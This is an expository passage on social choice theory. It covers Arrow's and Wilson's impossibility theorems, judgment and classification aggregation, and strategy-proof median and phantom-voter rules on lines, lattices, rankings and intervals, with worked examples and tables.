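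If the group's ranking may contain ties, a rule can handle the cyclic ballots by counting a 2–1 vote as a tie. But with the ballots *abc*, *abc* and *cab*, the votes on *a* against *c* and on *b* against *c* are both 2–1, so *c* ties with both. Then *a* and *b* must also tie, although all three voters rank *a* above *b*. The only rule left is total indifference, which ranks all outcomes equally at every profile.

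Dropping the requirement that the group's answers form a ranking does not necessarily help either. Hansson (1969), in *Group Preferences*, allowed the answers to form any pattern, including cycles. *Hansson's theorem for generalized social welfare functions* summarises the result that no rule satisfies all four of Hansson's conditions. One of them requires that there is always a best outcome, meaning one with nothing above it. Majority rule fails that condition at the cyclic ballots, where every outcome has another above it. Total indifference satisfies it by making every outcome best, so at least one of the other three conditions must exclude total indifference. The same paper proves an extension that requires a best outcome only in very special cases and therefore covers majority rule too.

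### Arrow's theorem in its two forms

Arrow's theorem reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anonymity or neutrality. In its first form, from 1950, it concerns rules that accept every profile of rankings, possibly with ties, and return a group ranking. If there are three or more outcomes, no such rule can be independent and also meet these conditions:

- **Positive association.** If *x* is above *y* in the group's ranking, it stays there when *x* rises on some ballots and nothing else changes.
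- **Non-imposition.** For any *x* and *y*, some profile puts *x* strictly above *y*.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Independence, positive association and non-imposition (Arrow's citizens' sovereignty) together imply efficiency. By non-imposition, the group ranks *x* above *y* at some profile. If every voter then moves *x* to the top of their ballot, the group still ranks *x* above *y* by positive association. Every voter now ranks *x* above *y*, so by independence the group must rank *x* above *y* at every profile where all voters do. A similar argument, switching voters one at a time, led from sovereignty to idempotence for strategy-proof rules.

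Arrow proves the rest for two voters. Suppose that on some question the group sides with voter 1 against voter 2, for example by placing *a* above *b* when voter 1 does and voter 2 does not. Then voter 1 wins every other disagreement. In each row of the table, a new win for voter 1 follows from an earlier win and a point on which both voters agree.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 1 already wins | Both agree | Voter 1 therefore wins |
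|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | *bca* | *a* above *b* | *b* above *c* | *a* above *c* |
| *bac* | *cba* | *a* above *c* | *b* above *a* | *b* above *c* |
| *bca* | *cab* | *b* above *c* | *c* above *a* | *b* above *a* |
| *cba* | *acb* | *b* above *a* | *c* above *b* | *c* above *a* |
| *cab* | *abc* | *c* above *a* | *a* above *b* | *c* above *b* |

By positive association, voter 1 also gets their way when voter 2 is indifferent, so voter 1 is a dictator. To avoid a dictator, the group must declare a tie whenever the voters disagree. But if the ballots are *abc* and *cab*, then *c* ties with both *a* and *b*, so *a* and *b* must also tie, even though both voters place *a* above *b*.

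In the theorem's later form, Arrow assumed efficiency directly and dropped positive association and non-imposition. Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, calls this the stronger statement. The efficiency it assumes follows from the conditions of the first form. Pairwise majority meets all the later form's conditions except the requirement that the result be a ranking.

Neither form needs to assume neutrality, because the other conditions imply it. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) shows that, under independence, efficiency and transitivity, the same function of the votes decides every pair. The first row of the table shows how this works if we replace voter 1 with any set of voters and voter 2 with everyone else. If the set can put *a* above *b*, it can also put *a* above *c*. An anonymous rule that satisfied these conditions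 would therefore also be neutral, and the cyclic ballots show that no such rule exists.

The theorem's importance depends on its independence condition. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, deny that it proves preferences impossible to aggregate. They regard independence as a simplicity constraint, and point out that scoring rules giving more points for each higher place satisfy all their other conditions. Almost all familiar methods for three or more outcomes violate independence. Groups that use them accept that the order of *x* and *z* can depend on where voters put *y*, as in Arrow's example.

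### Wilson's theorem

Without positive association, sovereignty does not imply efficiency, because the group could always do the opposite of what one voter wants. Robert Wilson proved in 1972 that little else is possible. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, state the result for ballots that may contain ties. If there are at least three outcomes, the rule is independent, and no outcome is ranked strictly above another at every profile, then the rule has a dictator, has a reversed dictator whose strict preferences the group always inverts, or makes the group indifferent among all outcomes at every profile.

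Total indifference satisfies a weak definition of sovereignty but not a strict one. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, distinguishes the two. The weak version requires that every *x* is sometimes ranked at least level with every *y*, while the strict version requires that *x* is sometimes ranked strictly above *y*. Arrow used the strict version, which leaves only the dictators and reversed dictators.

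Any neutral rule satisfies the weak version, since swapping *x* and *y* on every ballot swaps them in the result. An anonymous rule for two or more voters cannot have a dictator of either kind. By Wilson's theorem, the only anonymous, neutral and independent rule for two or more voters is therefore total indifference.

Malawski and Zhou show in *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* that Wilson's theorem follows from Arrow's. They prove that an independent rule without imposition either always yields total indifference, is efficient, or is anti-efficient, meaning that it reverses every unanimous preference. Reversing every result of an anti-efficient rule gives an efficient rule, which has a dictator by Arrow's theorem, so the original rule has a reversed dictator.

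Mossel gives a short direct proof for strict rankings. A voter is pivotal on a question if, for some answers from the others, that voter's answer decides the group's. Under strict non-imposition, the group's answer to each question can change, so every question has a pivotal voter. Suppose voter 1 is pivotal on *a* against *b*, and voter 2 on *b* against *c*.

1. Choose everyone else's answers on *a* against *b* so that voter 1 decides that question, and everyone else's answers on *b* against *c* so that voter 2 decides that one.
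2. On whether *c* is above *a*, let voter 1 give the opposite of their answer on *b* above *c*, and let every other voter give the opposite of their answer on *a* above *b*. Nobody then gives the same answer three times, so every ballot is a ranking, whatever voters 1 and 2 answer on the questions they decide.
3. The group's answer on *c* above *a* is now fixed. Voters 1 and 2 can make its other two answers the same, which gives a cycle.

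So one voter is pivotal on every question, and nobody else is pivotal on any. The group either follows this voter's answers on all three questions or inverts them on all three, because following some and inverting others would turn some ranking into a cycle. For n voters, the only rules left are n dictatorships and n reversed dictatorships.

More rules are available if some comparisons are fixed in advance. Mossel proves that every independent rule for strict rankings sorts the outcomes into blocks whose order never changes. Within a block of three or more, one voter is a dictator or a reversed dictator. Within a block of two, any method can be used to order the two outcomes. For example, the committee of three could always rank the small grant last and order the other two sizes by majority. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) describes a similar structure for ballots with ties and finds that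 dropping sovereignty "is not much help".

With three voters and three outcomes, there are 256 ways to decide each question from the votes, and so 256³ independent rules, about 16.8 million. By these results, only 1,536 of them always return a ranking: 6 whose ranking never changes, 1,524 that fix one outcome at the top or bottom while the order of the other two varies, 3 dictatorships, and 3 reversed dictatorships.

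| Condition added to independence | Rules that always return a strict ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 1,536 |
| Anonymity | 90 |
| Sovereignty (every outcome can be above every other) | 6 |
| Neutrality | 6 |
| Idempotence | 3 |
| Anonymity together with any one of the last three | 0 |

Idempotence here means only that the group adopts a ranking that everyone submits, but for independent rules it is equivalent to efficiency. If all voters place *x* above *y*, an independent rule must order *x* and *y* as it would if every voter had submitted the same ranking with *x* above *y*, so by idempotence it places *x* above *y*.

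Allowing occasional cycles adds little to the choice of independent rules. According to a result Mossel and Tamuz cite for strict rankings, an independent rule that returns a ranking for nearly every profile agrees on most profiles with an independent rule that always returns one.

### When the dictator is indifferent

If ballots may contain ties, a dictator's ballot does not settle questions on which the dictator is indifferent. Arrow presumed that others would decide those questions. Mossel and Tamuz work out exactly when letting others decide them yields a rule that still satisfies independence and produces a ranking.

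In one example, a company ranks *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, and the chief executive's strict preferences always prevail. If the chief executive is indifferent between *x* and *y*, another executive decides, and if that executive is also indifferent, *x* goes above *y*. If the chief executive is indifferent between *z* and *w*, the rest of the staff take a majority vote. This arrangement can meet all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. But the chief executive cannot leave the three comparisons among *x*, *y* and *z* to three different people, because their answers might form a cycle. Majority voting is sure to avoid cycles only for a pair whose position relative to the other outcomes is already settled.

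### Four rules for three voters

A group can still use a neutral and independent rule if its members' preferences are limited in a way that prevents cycles. Polyakov shows that the limits that work depend very little on the rule, provided it respects unanimity. A preference here is any complete list of answers to the pairwise questions, cyclic or not. A rule preserves a set of preferences if the result belongs to the set whenever all the ballots do.

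With three voters, only eight neutral and independent rules respect unanimity. Each is determined by which voters win when they are alone against the other two.

| Voters who win alone | Rule | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Majority | 1 |
| One | Dictatorship of that voter | 3 |
| Two | Majority after reversing the third voter's ballot | 3 |
| All three | Parity | 1 |

Polyakov proves that with five or more outcomes and any number of voters, every neutral and independent rule that respects unanimity preserves exactly the same sets of preferences as one of these four rules. This part of the theorem also holds for three or four outcomes.

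The parity rule puts *x* above *y* if an odd number of voters do. Rules of this type for larger groups ignore some voters and apply the same test to the rest, whose number must be odd. Polyakov compares the procedure to a children's counting-out game. With the ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, two voters place *a* above *b*, two place *b* above *c*, and two place *c* above *a*. Two is even, so the parity rule reverses all three comparisons and produces the opposite of the majority cycle.

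Suppose every voter puts *b* either first or last. Each voter then ranks *b* the same way against *a* as against *c*, so every neutral and independent rule does too. The group therefore also puts *b* first or last, so no cycle can arise, and all four rules return one of the same four rankings. If voters may instead submit any ranking that does not put *b* last, majority among three voters always returns such a ranking, but parity can produce a cycle. With the ballots *abc*, *bac* and *bca*, one voter places *a* above *b*, three place *b* above *c*, and one places *c* above *a*. All three numbers are odd, so parity places *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*.

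Apart from dictatorships, the rules equivalent to majority are exactly those under which extra support for an outcome never hurts it. Weighted voting is one of them if it never produces a tie and no voter has complete control, so it avoids cycles on the same sets of rankings as a simple majority of three. Arrow's theorem also follows from this theorem. The cyclic ballots show that neither majority nor parity preserves the set of all rankings. The rule that reverses one ballot preserves only sets that majority and parity both preserve, so it doesn't preserve the set of all rankings either, and only dictatorships remain.

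### Yes-or-no questions linked by logic

Logic can link questions, as transitivity does. Suppose the committee must judge whether a project is feasible (p), whether it is useful (q), and whether it is both.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the minority answer won on each question, the result would be no, no and yes, which is also inconsistent. Since each member holds one of four consistent positions, a rule that combines these into a consistent group position is again an aggregation rule f: Xⁿ → X, now with four outcomes.

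Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, in general, no anonymous, neutral and independent rule always gives complete and consistent answers if the agenda includes p, q and "p and q". Endriss (2022), in *Computational Social Choice 2022*, presents the result. List and Pettit call the combination of neutrality and independence systematicity. Suppose a group has an odd number of members, 2k + 1, of whom k accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and the rest accept neither. Then p, q and the denial of "p and q" have k + 1 supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three, and either outcome is inconsistent. With an even number of members, half can accept p and half deny it, so the group must accept both p and its denial, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

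Neutrality between propositions requires the group to treat two propositions alike if exactly the same people accept them. This is much more demanding than neutrality between outcomes in a ranking, where renaming the outcomes can turn any pairwise question into any other. With the propositions p, q and "p and q", by contrast, swapping p with "p and q" would make some consistent positions inconsistent. Only swapping p and q keeps all four consistent positions consistent.

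Zoi Terzopoulou and Ulle Endriss therefore proposed a weaker condition in 2021. If one proposition implies another and exactly the same people accept both, then the group may accept the first only if it also accepts the second. One rule that meets this condition has the group accept each of p, q and "p and q" if everyone does, and accept its denial otherwise. This rule is also anonymous, independent, complete and consistent. In the example, it rejects all three propositions. It violates full neutrality because it favours denials, just as the rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone agrees on a change favours the status quo.

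If each of the four positions must be possible, no other anonymous and independent rule works for this agenda. Under such a rule, whether a proposition passes depends only on how many votes it gets. Suppose everyone accepts q. Then "p and q" gets exactly as many votes as p. If q failed, "p and q" would fail too, however many votes it got. But it must be possible for "p and q" to pass, so q passes. Then "p and q" passes exactly when p does, so the same numbers of votes carry both. The same argument with p and q swapped shows that these numbers also carry q.

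Now suppose k votes are enough to pass a proposition. If k members accept both p and q, and others accept only p, then "p and q" passes, so p must pass with its larger number of votes. All three propositions therefore have the same quota, r. If r were smaller than the whole group, r members could accept p and a different set of r members could accept q. Both would pass, but "p and q" would fail because fewer than r members would accept it. The quota must therefore be unanimity.

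The rule above no longer works if the agenda also includes "p or q". By the same argument applied to denials, the group could then deny p only if everyone did, whereas the rule above denies p unless everyone accepts it. For two or more members, no rule can meet both conditions.

A group can also give up one of the other requirements. Endriss notes that most practical rules give up independence. A premise-based rule takes majority votes on p and q and derives the rest, so in the example the group accepts "p and q" although two of the three members reject it. A group that accepts only what everyone accepts, without defaults, keeps anonymity, neutrality and independence, but in the example it reaches no conclusion on any proposition. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it.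 With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition.

### Sorting objects into categories

Similar limits apply when a group classifies objects. In 2016, François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin studied a group whose members each put every object into one category and use every category at least once. The group's own classification must also use every category, which links the decisions about different objects. If there are at least three categories, any rule that respects unanimity and decides each object from the votes on that object alone must be a dictatorship.

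Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026), in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships*, allow the group to put an object in several categories. If residents disagree over whether an urban-greening project belongs under Biodiversity or Climate, the city can list it under both. Besides independence, Fioravanti and colleagues require that the group assign an object to a category only if at least one voter does, and that at least one supporter's classification would secure the assignment whatever the others reported. Each object and category then has a fixed set of voters, any one of whom can secure the assignment.

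Under anonymity, that set must include everyone, so the only remaining rule lists each object under every category that anyone proposed for it. The rule is neutral, and it always works because every voter uses every category, so none can end up empty. It is the opposite extreme from the rule for p and q, which accepts a proposition only if everyone does. Here a single vote is enough, so the rule can never reject a proposed category, and even in a large group one careless voter can add any object to any category.

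## Outcomes that lie in an order, and median rules

The committee's three grant sizes run from small to large, and many other outcomes, such as tax rates and speed limits, also lie on a line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking regardless of this order, including one that places both extremes above the middle. If preferences respect the order, an anonymous rule can be both idempotent and strategy-proof.

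A preference is single-peaked if it has one favourite outcome, the peak, and on each side of the peak ranks outcomes lower the farther they are from it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a voter whose peak is 2 must prefer 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, but may rank 1 anywhere below 2. Only 16 of the 120 strict rankings of five outcomes are single-peaked. Savaglio and Vannucci (2014) point out in *Strategy-proofness and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices* that definitions differ slightly. Moulin's original definition lets a voter be indifferent between two outcomes on the same side of the peak, but many later definitions do not. The same rules are strategy-proof under both.

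### The median and neutrality

As with the grant committee, the median fails full neutrality but respects reversal of the scale. When three voters name 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, the median is 2. Under full neutrality, swapping the names 1 and 2 would change the result to 1, but the median stays at 2. Reversing the scale turns the ballots into 5, 4 and 3 and moves the median to 4, which is the reverse of 2.

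No anonymous rule for five outcomes and two or more voters is fully neutral, so reversal-neutrality is the best available substitute. It is a weak condition, though, because a rule that always returns 3 satisfies it but is neither idempotent nor sovereign.

With an odd number of voters, the median is strategy-proof. A voter whose peak lies below the median can change the result only by voting above it, which moves the result further from that peak. The median is also the Condorcet winner if all preferences are strict. More than half the voters have peaks at or below the median, and they all prefer it to any higher outcome.

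### Phantom votes

Moulin proved in 1980 that, with vote-for-one ballots and single-peaked preferences, a rule is anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if it returns the median of the n real votes and n + 1 fixed votes. Kim Border and James Jordan later called the fixed votes phantom voters. The total number of votes, 2n + 1, is odd, so there is a middle vote even when n is even. For example, if two voters name 1 and 4 and the phantoms are at 1, 3 and 5, the outcome is 3.

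The proof starts with a single voter. The result of an honest ballot must lie between the voter's peak and any result the voter could get with another ballot, since otherwise a voter with some single-peaked preference would gain by casting the other ballot. With everyone else's votes fixed, let L be the result if this voter names 1, and H the result if the voter names 5. The voter gets whatever they name if it lies between L and H, and otherwise gets whichever of the two is nearer, so the result is the median of the voter's ballot, L and H. Each voter therefore has full control within a range that the others set, whereas a voter with a vote-for-one ballot had either no influence or full control when every ranking was admissible.

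Applying the same step to each voter in turn reduces any profile to profiles where everyone names 1 or 5. Under anonymity, the result at such a profile depends only on the number of 5s, so n + 1 results, called the phantoms, determine the whole rule. If k voters name 5 and the rest name 1, the median of the n votes and n + 1 phantoms is the (k + 1)th smallest phantom.

### Three voters on a scale from 1 to 5

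With three voters, the rule adds four phantom votes, for a total of seven. For example, the result is at least 4 when at least four of the seven votes are 4 or higher. Each phantom rule is therefore a list of quota rules, one for each question of the form "should the result be at least this high?"

| Phantoms | Real votes needed for at least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | 5 | Sovereign and idempotent | Respects reversal |
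|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | impossible | no | yes |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 (ordinary median) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 (lowest vote) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |

With phantoms at 2, 2, 4 and 4, the result always lies in the range from 2 to 4. If everyone names 1, the seven votes are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, and the middle one is 2, so the rule is not idempotent. It also violates sovereignty, because no profile leads to 1 or 5. Any strategy-proof rule that violates one of these two axioms also violates the other. A group might still want this rule, for instance if the law forbids the extremes.

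Moving one phantom to each end restores idempotence and sovereignty. With phantoms at 1, 2, 4 and 5, a unanimous vote for x puts at least four votes at or below x (the three real ones and the phantom at 1) and at least four at or above it, so x is the median. The rule still differs from the ordinary median, since votes of 1, 1 and 5 give 2 instead of 1. The outcome is 1 only when all three voters choose it.

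There are 70 ways to place four phantoms on five points, so 70 rules are anonymous and strategy-proof. Of these, 15 have a phantom at each end and are therefore sovereign and idempotent. They are also efficient, because the result always lies between the lowest and highest votes, and moving it in either direction would take it further from one of them. A rule respects reversal exactly when its phantoms are placed symmetrically, which is true of six of the 70. Only three rules have all these properties, and they are the second, third and fourth in the table.

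### Trees, products and lattices

The argument requires little more than a definition of when one outcome lies between two others. Three outcomes have a median if there is exactly one outcome that lies between every two of them. On a road network without loops, which mathematicians call a tree, their median is the point where the routes connecting them meet. If outcomes combine several scales, such as the size and length of a grant, their median combines the medians on each scale. Vladimir Danilov extended Moulin's result to trees in 1994.

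Distributive lattices include products of scales and many other ordered sets. In a lattice, some outcomes are higher than others, and any two have a lowest outcome at or above both (their join) and a highest outcome at or below both (their meet). The lattice is distributive if joins and meets combine as unions and intersections of sets do. An outcome lies between x and y if it is at or above their meet and at or below their join. The median of three outcomes is the join of their three pairwise meets. When the outcomes are sets of items, the median contains the items that appear in at least two of the three sets.

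Savaglio and Vannucci prove that if such a lattice has a top and a bottom, a rule is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences if and only if it can be built from ballots and fixed outcomes by repeatedly taking medians of three. The argument for a single voter is almost the same as on the line. Let L and H be the results when the voter names the bottom and the top. If the rule is strategy-proof, the result for a ballot x is at or above both L and the meet of x with H, and at or below both H and the join of x with L. In a distributive lattice, both bounds equal the median of x, L and H. The published version, *Strategy-proof aggregation rules and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices* (Savaglio and Vannucci, 2019), gives two further formulas for the same rules.

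Under anonymity, the rule again has n + 1 phantoms, each at or above the one before. Idempotence fixes the first at the bottom of the order and the last at the top, leaving the other n − 1 free.

On a line or a tree, a strategy-proof rule also prevents groups of voters from gaining by lying together. Savaglio and Vannucci show that this protection disappears in distributive lattices that are not lines. For example, suppose three voters decide two yes-or-no questions by majority, and they vote yes-no, no-yes and no-no. The result is no-no. If voters 1 and 2 each care most about the question on which they voted yes, both prefer yes-yes, and they can get it by both voting yes-yes. No voter can gain by lying alone.

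With three questions, majority voting on each question is still idempotent and strategy-proof, but it may no longer be efficient. Suppose the votes are yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, so the majority result is yes-yes-yes. If each voter cares more about the one question they lost than about the other two together, all three prefer no-no-no to this result.

Basili and colleagues use these lattice results to choose a standard for having enough. They describe each person by levels on several finite scales. A threshold system is a list of combinations of levels, none of which is at least as good as another on every scale. A person has enough if they match or exceed at least one of these combinations on every scale. A theorem Robert Dilworth published in 1960 implies that threshold systems form a distributive lattice, so medians exist. Under the simple majority rule, a combination is enough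 if it is enough under most members' systems.

For example, suppose a committee grades income and health from 0 to 2. Member 1 proposes the single threshold (1, 1), member 2 proposes (2, 0) and member 3 proposes (0, 2). Members 1 and 2 accept someone at (2, 1), and members 1 and 3 accept someone at (1, 2), but only one member accepts someone at each of the three proposed thresholds. The group therefore adopts (2, 1) and (1, 2) as its thresholds, a system that nobody proposed. Full neutrality would forbid this, because with five or more outcomes a neutral rule for three voters must return one of their proposals. Full neutrality ignores how the systems are related, and the compromise makes sense only because of those relations.

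### Rankings with and without ties

When the outcomes are rankings, the distance between two of them can be measured by the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs they order differently. For instance, *abc* and *cab* are two apart. A ranking lies between two others if it keeps every comparison on which they agree.

Strict rankings do not always have a median. The only other ranking between *abc* and *bca* is *bac*, the only other one between *bca* and *cab* is *cba*, and the only other one between *cab* and *abc* is *acb*. No ranking lies between all three pairs, so *abc*, *bca* and *cab* have no median. The same three ballots produce a majority cycle.

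Rankings with ties do have medians. For the three cyclic ballots, the median is a tie among all three outcomes. In their 2022 paper, Savaglio and Vannucci show that for an odd number of voters this median rule is the only strategy-proof one that is anonymous and bi-idempotent. On a line, by contrast, the rule that returns the lowest vote also has these three properties. The median minimises the total number of steps needed to reach the ballots, where each step merges two neighbouring levels of a ranking or splits one. Savaglio and Vannucci describe it as minimising the total Kemeny distance instead, which is false for the cyclic ballots. If a tie counts as half a disagreement with a strict preference, the three-way tie has a total distance of 4.5, while each submitted ranking has only 4.

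The median rule can also ignore a unanimous comparison. If the ballots are *abcd*, *cabd* and *dabc*, it ties *a*, *b* and *c* above *d*, although all three voters rank *a* above *b*.

### Semi-dictators

Athanasoglou and colleagues require strict rankings, so they cannot use medians. They call a rule Kemeny strategy-proof if no voter can bring the group's ranking nearer to their own by submitting a false one. This assumes, debatably, that voters care only about how many pairs the two rankings order differently. Suppose a professor ranks three job candidates *abc*, and the department will hire the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The rankings *bac* and *acb* are equally near to *abc*, but under *bac* the department hires *b* instead of *a* whenever both are available. But if voters may instead have any single-peaked preferences over strict rankings, neutral strategy-proof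 rules are dictatorial, a result that Athanasoglou and colleagues attribute to Bonkoungou (2018).

With Kemeny preferences, a neutral rule can give more than one voter a say. Under a semi-dictator rule, the group adopts one voter's ranking, except that the others decide the order within certain pairs of neighbouring positions. With three outcomes and two voters, for example, voter 1 might choose the top outcome and voter 2 the order of the remaining two. For two voters, Athanasoglou and colleagues prove that only semi-dictator rules are neutral, Kemeny strategy-proof and consistent with every comparison on which both voters agree. In larger groups, the other voters can decide each pair by majority, if their number is odd, or by some other neutral method. These rules also have all three properties, but nobody has yet described every rule that has them in larger groups.

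The pairs that the others decide must start more than two positions apart. Suppose they start at positions 1 and 3, the semi-dictator's ranking is *abcde*, and the other voter submits *badce*. The group then adopts *badce*, which orders two pairs differently from *abcde*. If the semi-dictator submits *acbde* instead, the other voter decides the pairs *a*, *c* and *b*, *d*. The other voter agrees with the semi-dictator's submitted order on both, so the group adopts *acbde*, which orders only one pair differently from *abcde*. If the pairs start at positions 1 and 4, the semi-dictator cannot gain in this way. So the others can decide at most one pair for three or four outcomes and two for five, while the semi-dictator fixes everything else.

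### Anonymous rules for strict rankings

If neutrality is dropped instead, two methods for ranking three outcomes can be Kemeny strategy-proof. One fixes a benchmark ranking and adopts the ranking nearest to it among those that keep every unanimous comparison. The other adopts the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance to the ballots. Both break ties by a fixed order of the six rankings. Athanasoglou and colleagues show that either method is Kemeny strategy-proof if and only if this order meets a regularity condition. For example, an order that lists the rankings by increasing distance from its first ranking meets the condition.

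With four outcomes, both methods can fail. Suppose the benchmark is *abcd* and two voters submit *cbda* and *dabc*. They agree only that *d* is above *a*. Several rankings that respect this agreement tie for nearest to the benchmark. Suppose the rule picks *dabc*, which is five pairs away from the first voter's ranking. If that voter submits *cbad* instead, the ballots agree on no pair, so the group adopts *abcd*, which is only four pairs away from *cbda*.

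For two voters and four outcomes, a computer search found a rule that is anonymous and Kemeny strategy-proof and respects unanimous comparisons. The rule singles out one outcome as the loser and ranks it as low as the unanimous comparisons allow. The loser comes last in 300 of the 576 profiles, and each of the other outcomes comes last in 92. Athanasoglou and colleagues suspect that no such rule exists for general numbers of voters and outcomes, but have not proved it.

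The ordinary median on a line always returns one of the votes. For strict rankings, no anonymous, Kemeny strategy-proof rule always returns one of the submitted rankings when there are three or more outcomes and an even number of voters. The same holds for four or more outcomes when the number of voters is a multiple of three.

There is a short proof for two voters. Suppose the ballots are *abc* and its reverse, *cba*, and the group adopts *abc*. Every other ranking is nearer to *cba* than *abc* is, so a voter who wants *cba* would gain by submitting any other ranking that could win against *abc*. Strategy-proofness therefore requires *abc* to win against every other ranking. By the same argument, either *bac* or its reverse, *cab*, must also win against every other ranking, including *abc*, which is impossible.

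The case of three voters and three outcomes is an exception. If one submitted ranking lies between the other two on the shortest path, it wins. This determines the winner for all ballots except the cyclic ones, for which the rule fixes in advance one winner from *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and one from *acb*, *bac* and *cba*. This gives nine anonymous rules. Letting a fixed voter decide each type of cycle gives nine neutral rules instead.

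The problem also disappears if the rankings themselves must be single-peaked along a common line. With an odd number of voters, the group can then put the median peak first and order the other outcomes by majority. This rule is anonymous and Kemeny strategy-proof, and it respects unanimous comparisons.

### Choosing an interval

Some groups must choose a range, such as the hours of a meeting or the sentences that a judge may impose. Majority voting on each point can leave a gap in the result. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller 2026) gives an example in which three people accept the ranges from 1 to 6, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5. A majority accepts the points between 2 and 3 and those between 4 and 5, but not those between 3 and 4. Taking the median of the lower endpoints and the median of the upper endpoints gives the range from 2 to 5. The lower median cannot exceed the upper one, because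 each person's lower endpoint is below their upper one.

Miller's main concern is the law, where courts often judge conduct by community standards. For example, in a defamation case, each member of the community may have their own view of how far left or right a respectable person's opinions can be. Miller's endpoint rules combine these views into one interval, which runs from the p-th lowest lower endpoint to the q-th highest upper endpoint, where p + q is at most n + 1. With p = q = 1, the community accepts anything between the lowest and highest limits anyone sets.

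Full neutrality makes little sense for points on a line, so Miller uses three weaker conditions. Ordinal neutrality requires that relabelling the points in any way that preserves their order, including by stretching the line unevenly, relabels the result in the same way. Direction neutrality requires the same for reversing the line. Translation equivariance, which is weaker than ordinal neutrality, requires only that moving every endpoint by the same amount moves the result by that amount.

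Anonymous and strategy-proof rules for intervals again use n + 1 phantoms, which are now intervals. Strategy-proofness here assumes that a voter prefers interval A to interval B if each endpoint of A lies between the corresponding endpoints of B and of the voter's ideal interval. A phantom endpoint at 10 violates translation equivariance, because it stays at 10 when all the votes move. Translation equivariance therefore allows only phantom endpoints infinitely far to the left or right, and the rules with such phantoms are exactly the endpoint rules. Direction neutrality then requires p = q. For three voters there are six endpoint rules, all idempotent, and two of them, the median and the rule with p = q = 1, satisfy direction neutrality.

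These conditions depend on the line being continuous. On the whole numbers, the only relabellings that preserve order are shifts, so ordinal neutrality also allows a rule that averages the endpoints and rounds them outwards. On the scale from 1 to 5, only the trivial relabelling preserves order, so the condition excludes no rules.

Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, also requires efficiency, for intervals within a bounded range. If the number of voters is odd, only the median rule is anonymous, strategy-proof and efficient. If it is even, no rule is all three. On a single line, by contrast, every idempotent phantom rule is efficient. The rule with p = q = 1 is not efficient for intervals. If one person proposes the range from 0 to 1 and two others propose 9 to 10, it returns 0 to 10, but all three may prefer 4 to 6 if one large error bothers them more than two moderate ones.

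The median avoids this problem because an interval has only two endpoints. Fewer than half the voters have a lower endpoint above the median lower endpoint, and fewer than half have an upper endpoint above the median upper endpoint. Together these two groups cannot include everyone, so moving both endpoints up would make at least one voter worse off. The same argument applies to the other three combinations of directions. With three coordinates, three groups of almost half can include everyone, as in the example with three yes-or-no questions.

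Yu proves that a rule for intervals protects against joint lies only if it fixes one endpoint in advance or depends on a single voter's ballot. An anonymous rule with this protection for two or more voters must therefore fix an endpoint, so it is neither sovereign nor idempotent.
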